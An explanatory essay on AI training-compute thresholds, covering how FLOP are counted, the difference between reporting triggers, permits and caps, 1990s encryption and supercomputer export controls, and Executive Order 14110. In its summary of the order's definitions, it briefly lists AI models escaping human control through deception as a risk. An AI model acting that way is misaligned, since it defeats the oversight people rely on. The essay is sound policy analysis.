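# Compute thresholds for AI and the charge that they ban mathematics

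## What a compute threshold measures and what it can require

A compute threshold is a number in a law or proposed law that picks out AI models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers by a computer. Since 2023, the United States has set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in rules for the largest models, and the European Union has set one of 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers and campaigners elsewhere have proposed others.

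Opponents of these rules have often said that they amount to regulating, or even banning, mathematics. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that "'Regulation' of AI (math) is the foundation of a new totalitarianism", and in March 2024 that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips"; *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument* (Hays, 2024) quotes both. By September 2024, AP's *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024) was reporting the complaint as the critics' usual objection. ABC News's copy of the story quotes Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, objecting to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do".

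These wordings make two different claims. Andreessen's is that a model is mathematics, so any rule about models is a rule about mathematics. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, responded to that claim at a conference in November 2024. He argued that by the same reasoning a brain is mathematics too, since neurons fire and add up signals, and so is everything else in the universe. His reply works against Andreessen's broad claim, but Horowitz's is narrower and harder to dismiss, because a compute threshold does count arithmetic, and a legislature could forbid anyone to do more than a set amount of it. Whether a particular law does so depends on what its text requires or forbids once the threshold is crossed.

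### Why training is mostly matrix multiplication

A neural network consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, most of them arranged in tables called matrices. To process text, the computer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. Multiplying two matrices means pairing each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplying the paired entries and adding up the products. If both matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the result has a million entries. Each entry requires 1,000 multiplications and nearly as many additions, so the whole product takes about 2 × 10^9 FLOP.

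Training runs this process in two directions. In the forward pass, the network produces a guess, typically about which token comes next. In the backward pass, the computer works out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error, then adjusts the parameters slightly. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) explains that every matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass, each taking as many operations as the original. One traces the error back to the layer's inputs, and the other traces it to the layer's parameters.

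A network does other things between these multiplications, such as rescaling its numbers or setting the negative ones to zero, but they add almost nothing to the count. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, measured one layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Matrix multiplication made up 99.80% of the floating-point operations in training it, but only 61% of the running time, because the chip spent much of the rest moving numbers in and out of memory. BERT is tiny by present standards, and the shares will differ in newer models. Matrix multiplication still dominates, though, and Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025), in *All in on MatMul?*, complain that the whole field has built its hardware and research around it.

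The slogan is partly true in a literal sense, and at least one prominent supporter of thresholds readily accepts this. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told AP that these systems are mostly "just multiplying big tables of numbers together". Weather forecasts and video games also rely on multiplying matrices. A threshold on training compute does not apply to those uses, since it counts only the operations used to train an AI model.

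### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations that it takes to train a model. A common rule of thumb gives it as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The factor of 6 comes from the forward and backward passes. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, or 2 FLOP, and the backward pass takes twice as many, adding 4. The rule leaves out some work, chiefly the step in which a model compares tokens with one another, because that step multiplies intermediate results together without using parameters. For most purposes the omission is harmless. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares the rule with a component-by-component count and finds little difference.

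By this rule, training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times a threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of a threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26, the same model would need about 41 trillion tokens. The developer can make this estimate before renting any chips.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by the time they run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Real training jobs run well below top speed, so the calculation has to use the speed the chips actually reached.

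Neither method determines which work counts toward the total. Developers usually begin with pre-training, a long stage in which the model learns from a mass of text, and then use shorter stages to teach it to follow instructions or solve problems. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They wrote in 2024 that later stages usually added about 1% to the compute and, except for one small robotics model, at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, and that other firms often repeat those stages many times on the same model. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act instead counts everything meant to improve a model before release, including the generation of artificial training data. The 1% figure is probably too low for newer models that go through long reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is adjusted to favour whatever earned a reward. The choice of definition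 can affect whether the law applies to a model near the threshold.

### How much is 10^26 FLOP?

10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. That many operations is enough for about 50 quadrillion multiplications of the 1,000-by-1,000 matrices described above. A single processor running at 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of a good gaming graphics card at this kind of arithmetic, would take about 32,000 years to perform them.

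Developers reach 10^26 FLOP by running many chips at once. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip since 2023, has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and a well-run job might get 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At this rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days.

At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million, which is still roughly right at current prices. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median advertised price in November 2026 at $1.60 an hour for a group of chips that includes the H100, which would lower the total to about $111 million. That group also includes slower, cheaper chips, so an H100 probably costs more than the median. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also reports a 40% rise in H100 rents in the spring of 2026. The newest chips rent for a median of $5.45 an hour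 in Sarı's index, but they perform more operations per hour. These totals cover one successful run and exclude salaries, data and failed attempts.

Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes a large industrial project, so nobody does it by accident or by doing mathematics in the ordinary sense. But the number of companies able to afford such a project keeps changing. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, the largest training runs would go from 3.8 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about eight months. They also warn that a fixed threshold will cover less wealthy developers as the price of computation falls.

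Public discussion often confuses FLOP, an amount of work, with FLOP/s, a speed. ABC News printed the AP story with an American threshold of 10^26 operations "per second", while the story's opening on the website of Tulane University's Murphy Institute correctly gives the figure as a total. A computer running at 10^26 FLOP/s would need some 250 billion H100s. Some rules use FLOP/s for a different purpose. Heim and Koessler note that the American executive order of 2023 also required reporting of computing clusters above a certain speed, whether or not they were used for training.

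### Why lawmakers count compute

Legislators would presumably rather measure danger directly, but they cannot test a model that does not exist yet. A developer can estimate training compute in advance from the planned size of the model and its data. Compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, by which a model's errors fall as its training compute grows, and models with fewer errors tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler add that compute tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms, and that the companies that rent out chips can check the figure without learning a developer's secrets. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) emphasise in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which a government can find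 far more easily than data or code. Lawyers also generally prefer a clear line, and an article in JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, argues that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. Critics dispute how closely compute tracks risk, and Heim and Koessler themselves call it an imperfect proxy that should serve only as a first filter.

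### Trigger, permit threshold and cap

A law can attach three quite different consequences to the same compute threshold. A company that plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a country whose law sets a threshold of 10^26 could face any of the three.

A law might require any developer that trains a model above the compute threshold to send a ministry the results of its safety tests within thirty days. The threshold is then a trigger for the reporting duty, and training remains lawful both above and below it. A developer would break this law by failing to send the results, not by doing too much computation.

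The law might instead set a permit threshold, which would prohibit anyone from starting a run above 10^26 FLOP until a national agency has approved the plan. The company would have to describe the model and its safeguards to the agency. It could perform all 2 × 10^26 operations if the agency approved, but would otherwise have to stay below the threshold. Starting the larger run without approval would be an offence even if the model turned out to be harmless.

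A cap is simpler because it involves no forms or tests. Nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, so the company must halve its planned compute or drop the plan.

Road law also uses thresholds in different ways. A toll for lorries over 12 tonnes uses weight to decide who pays, and nobody would call it a ban on weight. A bridge closed to lorries over 12 tonnes does limit weight for everyone who wants to cross. Horowitz's phrase about how much mathematics people may do describes a cap accurately, and it describes a permit threshold fairly well when the authority refuses a permit, but it is false of a trigger. Even a cap limits only the amount of computation used for one purpose, so the company in the example could use the other 10^26 operations for climate models.

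People who worked on these rules were familiar with the distinction. Sastry and colleagues list reporting of training compute, joint control of risky training runs by several parties, and "compute caps" as separate tools, and they disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable. Analysts for a California Assembly committee wrote that the state's AI safety bill, SB 1047, created no licensing regime and did not ban AI above a compute threshold, meaning that it contained neither a permit threshold nor a cap. Much of the public argument ignored this distinction. Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, an essay against the 2023 executive order, compares the order to imaginary 1970s regulations limiting the speed of microprocessors or "how large a number" they could compute. Those imaginary rules are caps, so the comparison holds only if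 the order contained one.

Some laws will not fit neatly into one kind. A trigger with duties that no developer can meet would stop training just as a cap would, and so would a permit requirement if the agency never grants permits. A trigger that requires a developer to write a safety plan before training is hard to distinguish from a permit threshold if an official may reject the plan. The useful test for each law or proposal since 2023 is therefore whether a developer who meets all of its requirements is always allowed to finish the training run, allowed only with someone's consent, or never allowed.

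A critic can accept all of this and still object to a trigger, expecting it to become something stricter. *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a commentary on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes opponents who treated a request for reports as if regulators would slowly strangle "the very core of mathematics itself". The commentary calls the fear misplaced in this case but agrees that rules often tighten in this way. One reader of the commentary thought the critics' alarm had some basis. He argued that the order demanded little but brought terms such as "compute thresholds" into government documents, and that officials can easily attach a heavier duty to an existing definition later. On this view, the harm lies in putting the number into the rules at all. The view rests on a prediction about what governments will do next, which the wording of a reporting rule cannot confirm or refute.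 Earlier cases in which governments used numerical thresholds to regulate computation are better evidence.

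## Export controls on encryption and fast computers in the 1990s

In the 1990s, US export rules set one threshold for encryption software, based on the length of the secret key, and another for computers, measured in operations per second. Some veterans of the encryption dispute, which reached the courts, later used its language in the argument over AI.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption turns a readable message into one that only the holder of a key can read. Modern methods use an algorithm, which is a fixed series of mathematical steps, and the key is a secret number used in those steps. Few people outside governments and armies worked with encryption until the 1970s. In the early 1990s the United States still classed encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. In December 1996 President Clinton transferred control of nonmilitary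 encryption exports to the Commerce Department, but exporters still needed a licence.

Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States, but "export" covered more than mailing a disk abroad. As the Ninth Circuit explained in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), it included putting a program on a website that foreigners could open, or giving it to a foreign national in the country.

The threshold was set by key length. A key of 40 binary digits, or bits, has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and an eavesdropper with a fast computer can try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit one. From 1992 the government readily allowed exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. It raised the limit to 56 bits in 1997 for companies that promised to give the authorities a way to recover keys, dropped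 that condition at the end of 1998, and removed most of the remaining limits in January 2000. The threshold determined which exports needed a permit, and it was an indirect measure of the computation needed to guess a key. As computers got faster, keys of a given length became steadily easier to find. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine for about $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

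The rules also treated the same program differently on paper and on disk. Printed source code needed no licence, while the identical text on a floppy disk did, though officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. Protesters exploited this difference. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote an email-encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, had come under criminal investigation after the program appeared on the internet. In 1995 MIT Press published its source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the software from it. Adam Back, a British cryptographer, condensed the widely used RSA algorithm into a few lines of the programming language Perl. Sympathisers printed the lines on T-shirts with a warning that the shirt was a munition, but no court ever ruled on whether it was.

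### Bernstein and the licence to publish

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He had noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. With Snuffle, he showed how to build encryption from any such function, which made the distinction look absurd. He described the method in a mathematical paper and in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and later added instructions in English. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, it told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. After he sued, the department said it had never meant to restrict the paper.

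The slogan about banning mathematics would have described this episode fairly well, because a professor of mathematics needed the government's permission to publish a piece of mathematics in the form his colleagues used.

Bernstein's suit began as *Bernstein v. Department of State*. A district judge ruled for him, and on 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. The majority first had to decide whether source code counts as expression under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Source code is the text of a program as a person writes it, and a computer cannot run it until another program, a compiler, translates it into the ones and zeros of object code. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to convey ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. They used an example from Harold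 Abelson, a computer scientist at MIT. The definition of a square root does not explain how to find one, but a few lines of code can express exactly an ancient method for doing so, which is to guess, divide the number by the guess, average the guess and the result, and repeat until the answer is close enough.

The government replied that code also controls machines, and that it wanted to regulate only that function. The majority objected that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and the government could then license speech on the same grounds. They found that the code was expression and treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, meaning a rule that requires official approval before publication. American courts accept such restraints only with strict safeguards, and these rules had almost none. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent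 with national security or foreign policy. The 90-day deadline no longer applied once they referred an application to the President, and no court could review the final decision. The judges added that they had "no doubt" a licence requirement for publishing mathematical equations would face the same scrutiny.

The majority judges also stressed that their ruling was narrow. They wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and they gave no opinion on object code. They distinguished the flow of scientific ideas from the export of encryption products. Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought that even source code was mainly a tool, because most people who obtained it wanted to keep their messages secret and had no interest in reading it. He also thought the exemption for print suggested that the rules were not aimed at ideas.

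The opinion lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) before a larger panel and withdrew the first opinion. People cite that opinion for the proposition that code is speech, but it has no force as precedent, though its reasoning may persuade another court. According to the filings listed on EFF's page about the case, the court postponed the new argument to March 2000. By then the government had relaxed its rules, and the larger panel never ruled on the merits. The case returned to the district court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government said that it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against work like Bernstein's.

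### What Junger settled

The firmer precedent comes from Ohio, where Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post some encryption programs on his website. According to *Junger v. Daley*, the ACLU of Ohio's summary of the case, he also worried that the rules might keep him from admitting foreign students. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, including the code, but he needed a licence to export it electronically if it contained controlled software.

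Junger lost in the district court but won a partial victory on appeal. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. Unlike the Ninth Circuit panel, it did not strike down the licensing rules. It said that courts should consider what code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh free speech if the government shows that the harm is real and the rule would reduce it. Because the rules had just changed, the Sixth Circuit sent the case back to the district court without deciding whether the government had met that test.

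### From publishing code to training a model

Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish text, and neither court considered a limit on how much computation a person may perform. Publishing a training algorithm today is much the same as what they did, and *Junger* protects it fairly clearly, but neither case establishes a right to run that algorithm on 100,000 chips for a month.

Publishing code and running it are not perfectly separate acts. The *Bernstein* majority noted that cryptographers compile each other's code and attack the working program, so running code is part of how they test ideas. An AI researcher could fairly say the same of training, since a scientist who may publish a hypothesis but not run the experiment has lost something. But many laws make experiments harder without anyone treating them as censorship. The Ninth Circuit panel gave the example of building permits. A town could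 abuse its permit law to stop a newspaper from building a printing plant, but the law applies to buildings in general and gives officials few chances to control what anyone prints. A compute threshold for training is more like a building permit than a licence to publish.

The panel objected above all that officials could refuse permission for almost any reason and take as long as they liked to decide. If a court did accept that training is expression, a threshold that required a permit and gave officials the same discretion would be the most open to legal challenge. A threshold that only required reporting would leave the developer free to train, although the developer might still object that a mandatory report is forced speech.

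Publishing a finished model falls somewhere between the two acts. A developer can argue that if source code is speech, so are a model's parameters, or weights. The developer can also point out that researchers exchange weights to study them, and that musical scores count as speech even though most people cannot read them. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, rejected the argument in the online publication Lawfare in 2024, writing that there is no "general First Amendment right" to distribute model weights. The difficulty is that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody writes weights and nobody can read billions of them to learn what someone meant. Weights look more like object code, and the *Bernstein* panel did not decide whether object code is speech. Even if weights did count as speech, under *Junger* the government could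 still restrict their release by proving a serious enough danger.

### Limits in operations per second

The controls on computers didn't raise free speech questions, but they were closer in form to a compute threshold. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of speed like FLOP/s. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, cautioned in its 1998 report *Export Controls* that the rating indicated raw power, not how well a machine would do a particular job.

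The government worried that other countries would use fast computers to design weapons and break codes. In 1992 it required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the limit to 1,500 (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). From January 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. Exporters could ship to close allies, in Tier 1, without a licence. The government allowed practically no exports to the seven countries in Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea. Most of the argument was about Tier 3, a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. A civilian buyer there could receive a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and a military buyer one of up to 2,000.

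Late in 1997 Congress also required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy Department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

### The Power Mac G4

Apple announced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for ordinary buyers, in August 1999. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) includes a table of manufacturers' estimates in which two single chips for personal computers exceed the 2,000 MTOPS line: the G4's 400 MHz processor, at 2,469, and AMD's rival Athlon, at 2,130. Intel's fastest Pentium III was rated at 1,710.

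Apple used this in its advertising. *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, a Pessimists Archive newsletter article, quotes Steve Jobs, then Apple's interim chief executive, saying that the government classified the G4 as a supercomputer and that "we are prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide". A television advertisement showed the machine surrounded by tanks and, according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”*, ended by calling Pentium PCs harmless. A PC with one Pentium III did fall below the threshold, by the ratings in GAO's table.

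Jobs's number probably comes from adding the 50 countries in Tier 3 to the seven in Tier 4, which gives 57, but "prohibited" was accurate only for Tier 4. To sell to a civilian buyer in a Tier 3 country, Apple had to notify the government and wait. GAO found that the government approved 4,092 computers above 2,000 MTOPS for Tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999, nearly half of them for China. Only 141 of these needed a licence because the buyer or the use might be sensitive. The count excludes refusals, so it does not measure how often the government refused, but it does show that a rating above 2,000 MTOPS did not amount to a ban.

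Apple found the rules a nuisance, and Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) reported that one of the company's marketing directors doubted the problem would go away quickly. But the government had already begun raising the limits before the G4 appeared. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), published on 3 August, immediately raised the civilian limit for Tier 3 from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS. It also scheduled a rise from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS in both the military limit and the level for advance notice. These changes took effect only on 23 January 2000, because Congress had required a report and a delay of 180 days before the notice level could change. The G4 therefore remained over the old limit for about five months.

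Later retellings usually omit these details. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes the machine as banned from export to the listed countries. Freethink and Pessimists Archive present the story as a warning about regulating AI by computing power.

### Who moves the number

The limit kept rising after the G4. These are the speeds, as McLoughlin and Fergusson give them, that a civilian buyer in a Tier 3 country could receive without a licence:

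| Change | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years. The increase was needed to exempt ordinary computers, since by 2004 most new desktops ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Had the 1996 limits stayed in place, exporters would have needed supercomputer licenses to sell office computers to a shop in Delhi.

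Officials based the new limits on what manufacturers were about to sell. The 12,300 limit matched an eight-processor Pentium machine due in mid-2000, and The New York Times (1999) reported that the computer industry had proposed the figure. When the administration chose 28,000 in August 2000, it expected machines rated at 26,000 to be widely available within months. The 190,000 limit matched a popular type of 32-processor server.

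This kept the rules off ordinary buyers, but it also meant that the limit no longer reflected how dangerous a computer could be. The administration conceded in 1999 that computers of any speed could do important military work. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, well under half the speed of the G4. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) criticized the President's latest report for covering only 22 of 172 known military applications that ran on machines below the new limit. GAO had already asked the Commerce Department to define "widely available", the phrase used to justify each increase, and the department had answered that it was a matter of judgment. GAO made similar criticisms of the next two increases.

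By 2000 the measure used to set the limits, MTOPS, was failing too. GAO found that people had linked ordinary computers, using parts anyone could buy, into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. The rating also depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored factors such as the time it took to fetch data from memory. By mid-2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with the weighted teraflop, which gives a computer's speed in trillions of operations per second.

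Only some of this applies to a threshold on training compute. Developers cannot avoid such a threshold by linking machines together, because every operation in the training run counts wherever it takes place. A desktop computer also cannot cross it merely by getting faster, the way the G4 crossed the export limit. If each of its theoretical operations counted as one FLOP, a G4 would have needed about 1.3 billion years to reach 10^26. But a fixed threshold can catch smaller AI developers by accident as training gets cheaper. Whether that happens depends on who may change the threshold and how long a change takes. In 1999, Apple's delay came from a waiting period that Congress had written into the law.

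## Executive Order 14110: a duty to report

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the first American rule to set a threshold on training compute. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security was responsible for carrying it out. The same office, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, had administered the limits on encryption and fast computers in the 1990s.

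An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, so it can impose a duty on private companies only where a statute already gives the president that power. This one filled 36 pages of the Federal Register and also dealt with privacy, hiring, health care and much else. The compute thresholds are in section 4.2, where Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building the largest models.

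### Who had to report, and what

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied to companies that were developing, or had shown they intended to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". To meet the definition, a model must be trained on broad data, generally by predicting parts of that data without human labels, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and work in a wide range of contexts. It must also be very good, or easy to make very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. Such a model meets the definition even if its released version has safeguards.

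A covered company had to tell the government about its current and planned training and how it protected that training from intruders. It had to say who owned and held the model's weights and how it secured them. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities, and describe what it had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Under this wording, a company that had run no such tests did not have to send any results. The section also set no pass mark, so a company whose model did badly had to report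 the result and its response but could carry on training.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. Section 705 allows the president to require reports and records from anyone, inspect their books and take sworn testimony, including to study what American industry can do. The Commerce Department explained how it interpreted this power when it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and security software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which companies could produce the most capable models and whether those models were reliable and secure.

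### The three thresholds

Biden told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions that would make a model or a computing cluster reportable. Section 4.2 set three thresholds to apply until it did so. The last column below converts them into Nvidia H100s, assuming the chips run at peak speed for the cluster and at 40% of peak for training.

| Threshold | What it applied to | Equivalent in H100s |
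|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Training any model | 100,000 chips for 29 days |
| 10^23 operations | Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | 100 chips for 29 days |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Top speed of a computing cluster | 100,000 chips |

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. Biological sequence data means strings such as the letters of a genome or the amino acids in a protein. The order does not explain the lower number, but presumably a model trained on such data could help design a pathogen while still much smaller than a large chatbot. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^23 operations would cost about $140,000, which a university laboratory or a small company could afford. The claim that the order affected only giant firms is therefore doubtful for the biological threshold, though it was true of the general one.

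The cluster threshold measured speed, like the earlier MTOPS limits. It applied to machines in a single data centre with network links of more than 100 gigabits per second. Any person or organisation that acquired, built or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they had no plans for a large model. A cluster just over this threshold could finish a run of 10^26 operations, the general threshold for training runs, in about a month.

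The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on how their speed is rated. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, does about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the kind used in the table, so about 44,000 would be enough. Both chips are about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which would cut the figures to around 50,000 H100s or 22,000 B200s. Manufacturers also advertise speeds with "sparsity", a feature that skips some of the zeros in a matrix and doubles the rated speed again, halving the number of chips needed. The order referred only to a theoretical maximum for training AI, so an owner of 30,000 H100s could reasonably have wondered whether to report.

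The order's definitions support the critics' claim that the government was counting mathematics, but the count only determined who had to file a report. Section 3 defined a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The thresholds also counted integer operations, so a developer could not avoid reporting by switching to whole numbers.

### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

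A foreign developer can train a large model on chips rented from an American cloud company. Section 4.2 therefore also told the Commerce Department to propose regulations for these companies. If a foreign customer used their services to train a model with potential for malicious hacking, they would have to report the training run and the customer's identity.

Until the department chose its own test for such models, a model would count only if it took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the order's speed and network conditions. A huge run spread across several smaller clusters would therefore not have counted.

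Some foreign customers rent American computing power through a reseller in another country. Providers would have had to bar any foreign reseller that did not report such training runs to them, and pass on any reports they received to the government. Related proposed regulations would have made providers ensure that resellers verified their foreign customers' identities. Resellers would have had to keep records of customers' names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses they logged in from.

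These duties rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015. That Act lets a president restrict transactions as well as ask about them, so critics had more reason to worry about its use here than about the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act. Even so, under the training provision the government would have learned who was training what, but officials could not have refused a customer because the planned model was too large. A reseller could lose its supply for failing to report a large training run, but not merely for hosting one.

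### No cap, no permit and no limit on publishing

Section 4.2 did not limit the compute used to train a model, although essays and jokes responding to the order called it a speed limit on computers. A company could train a model with 10^26 operations, or with 10^28, without breaking any rule. It had to report its plans but did not need a permit. It did not have to wait for an answer, and no official could reject the plans.

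The section also didn't restrict publishing research, so researchers could publish a training method, a proof or the code for a new kind of network without telling anyone. For published weights, the order required only a consultation. Section 4.6 directed the Secretary of Commerce to ask companies, academics and the public about the risks and benefits of models whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which ran the consultation, recounts this in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

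Bernstein had needed a licence to post four pages of code. Section 4.2 would not even have required him to report it. Crossing one of the section's thresholds triggered reporting requirements, and a developer that met those requirements was always free to finish its training run.

### From survey to revocation

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning models covered by the order. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter, and gave the public a month to comment.

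Under the proposal, a company planning to start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in August would have had to email the department by 15 April, because each notice had to list the reportable activities planned for the following six months. The department would then have sent questions about the training, the security of the weights and the results of red-teaming, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to answer follow-up questions. The proposal would not have required the company to delay its August start during this process. After its last reportable activity, the company would have had to confirm once a quarter, for seven quarters, that it had nothing new to report.

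The department kept the general threshold at 10^26 and left biological models to a separate survey. It stated that one multiplication followed by one addition counts as two operations, and that training includes later stages such as reinforcement learning. For clusters, it raised the network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, and specified that owners should rate their chips without sparsity. Under the last change, the cluster of 30,000 H100s would have fallen short of 10^20 FLOP/s on either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

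Officials estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time, all of them rich technology firms. They expected answering to take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The department promised to treat the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act.

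The department seems never to have made the rule final. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November 2024, and the order behind it lasted only nine more weeks. The department therefore used its reporting power mainly for the January survey.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda cancelled by the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Its opening attacks diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but does not mention AI. A second order, published in the Federal Register (2025) at the end of the month, dealt with AI directly. In it, Trump described some existing AI policies as barriers to innovation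 and told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI, as far as the law allowed.

The national emergency over hacking that Biden had used for the cloud provisions did not end with his order. In a March 2025 letter to Congress, which accompanied the White House list of revocations, Trump said the emergency remained in effect. A later president could therefore revive the cloud provisions without declaring a new one.

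### The export rule of January 2025

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a much stricter rule that also used 10^26. It took effect on 13 January, although exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. It was based on export-control law, including a 2018 statute, not on the Defense Production Act. The law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes the rule's two main parts as a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips and the first export controls on the weights of AI models.

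The part of the rule on weights applied to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Exporters would have needed authorisation to send these weights to a broad set of countries if training the model had taken 10^26 operations or more, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by another law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

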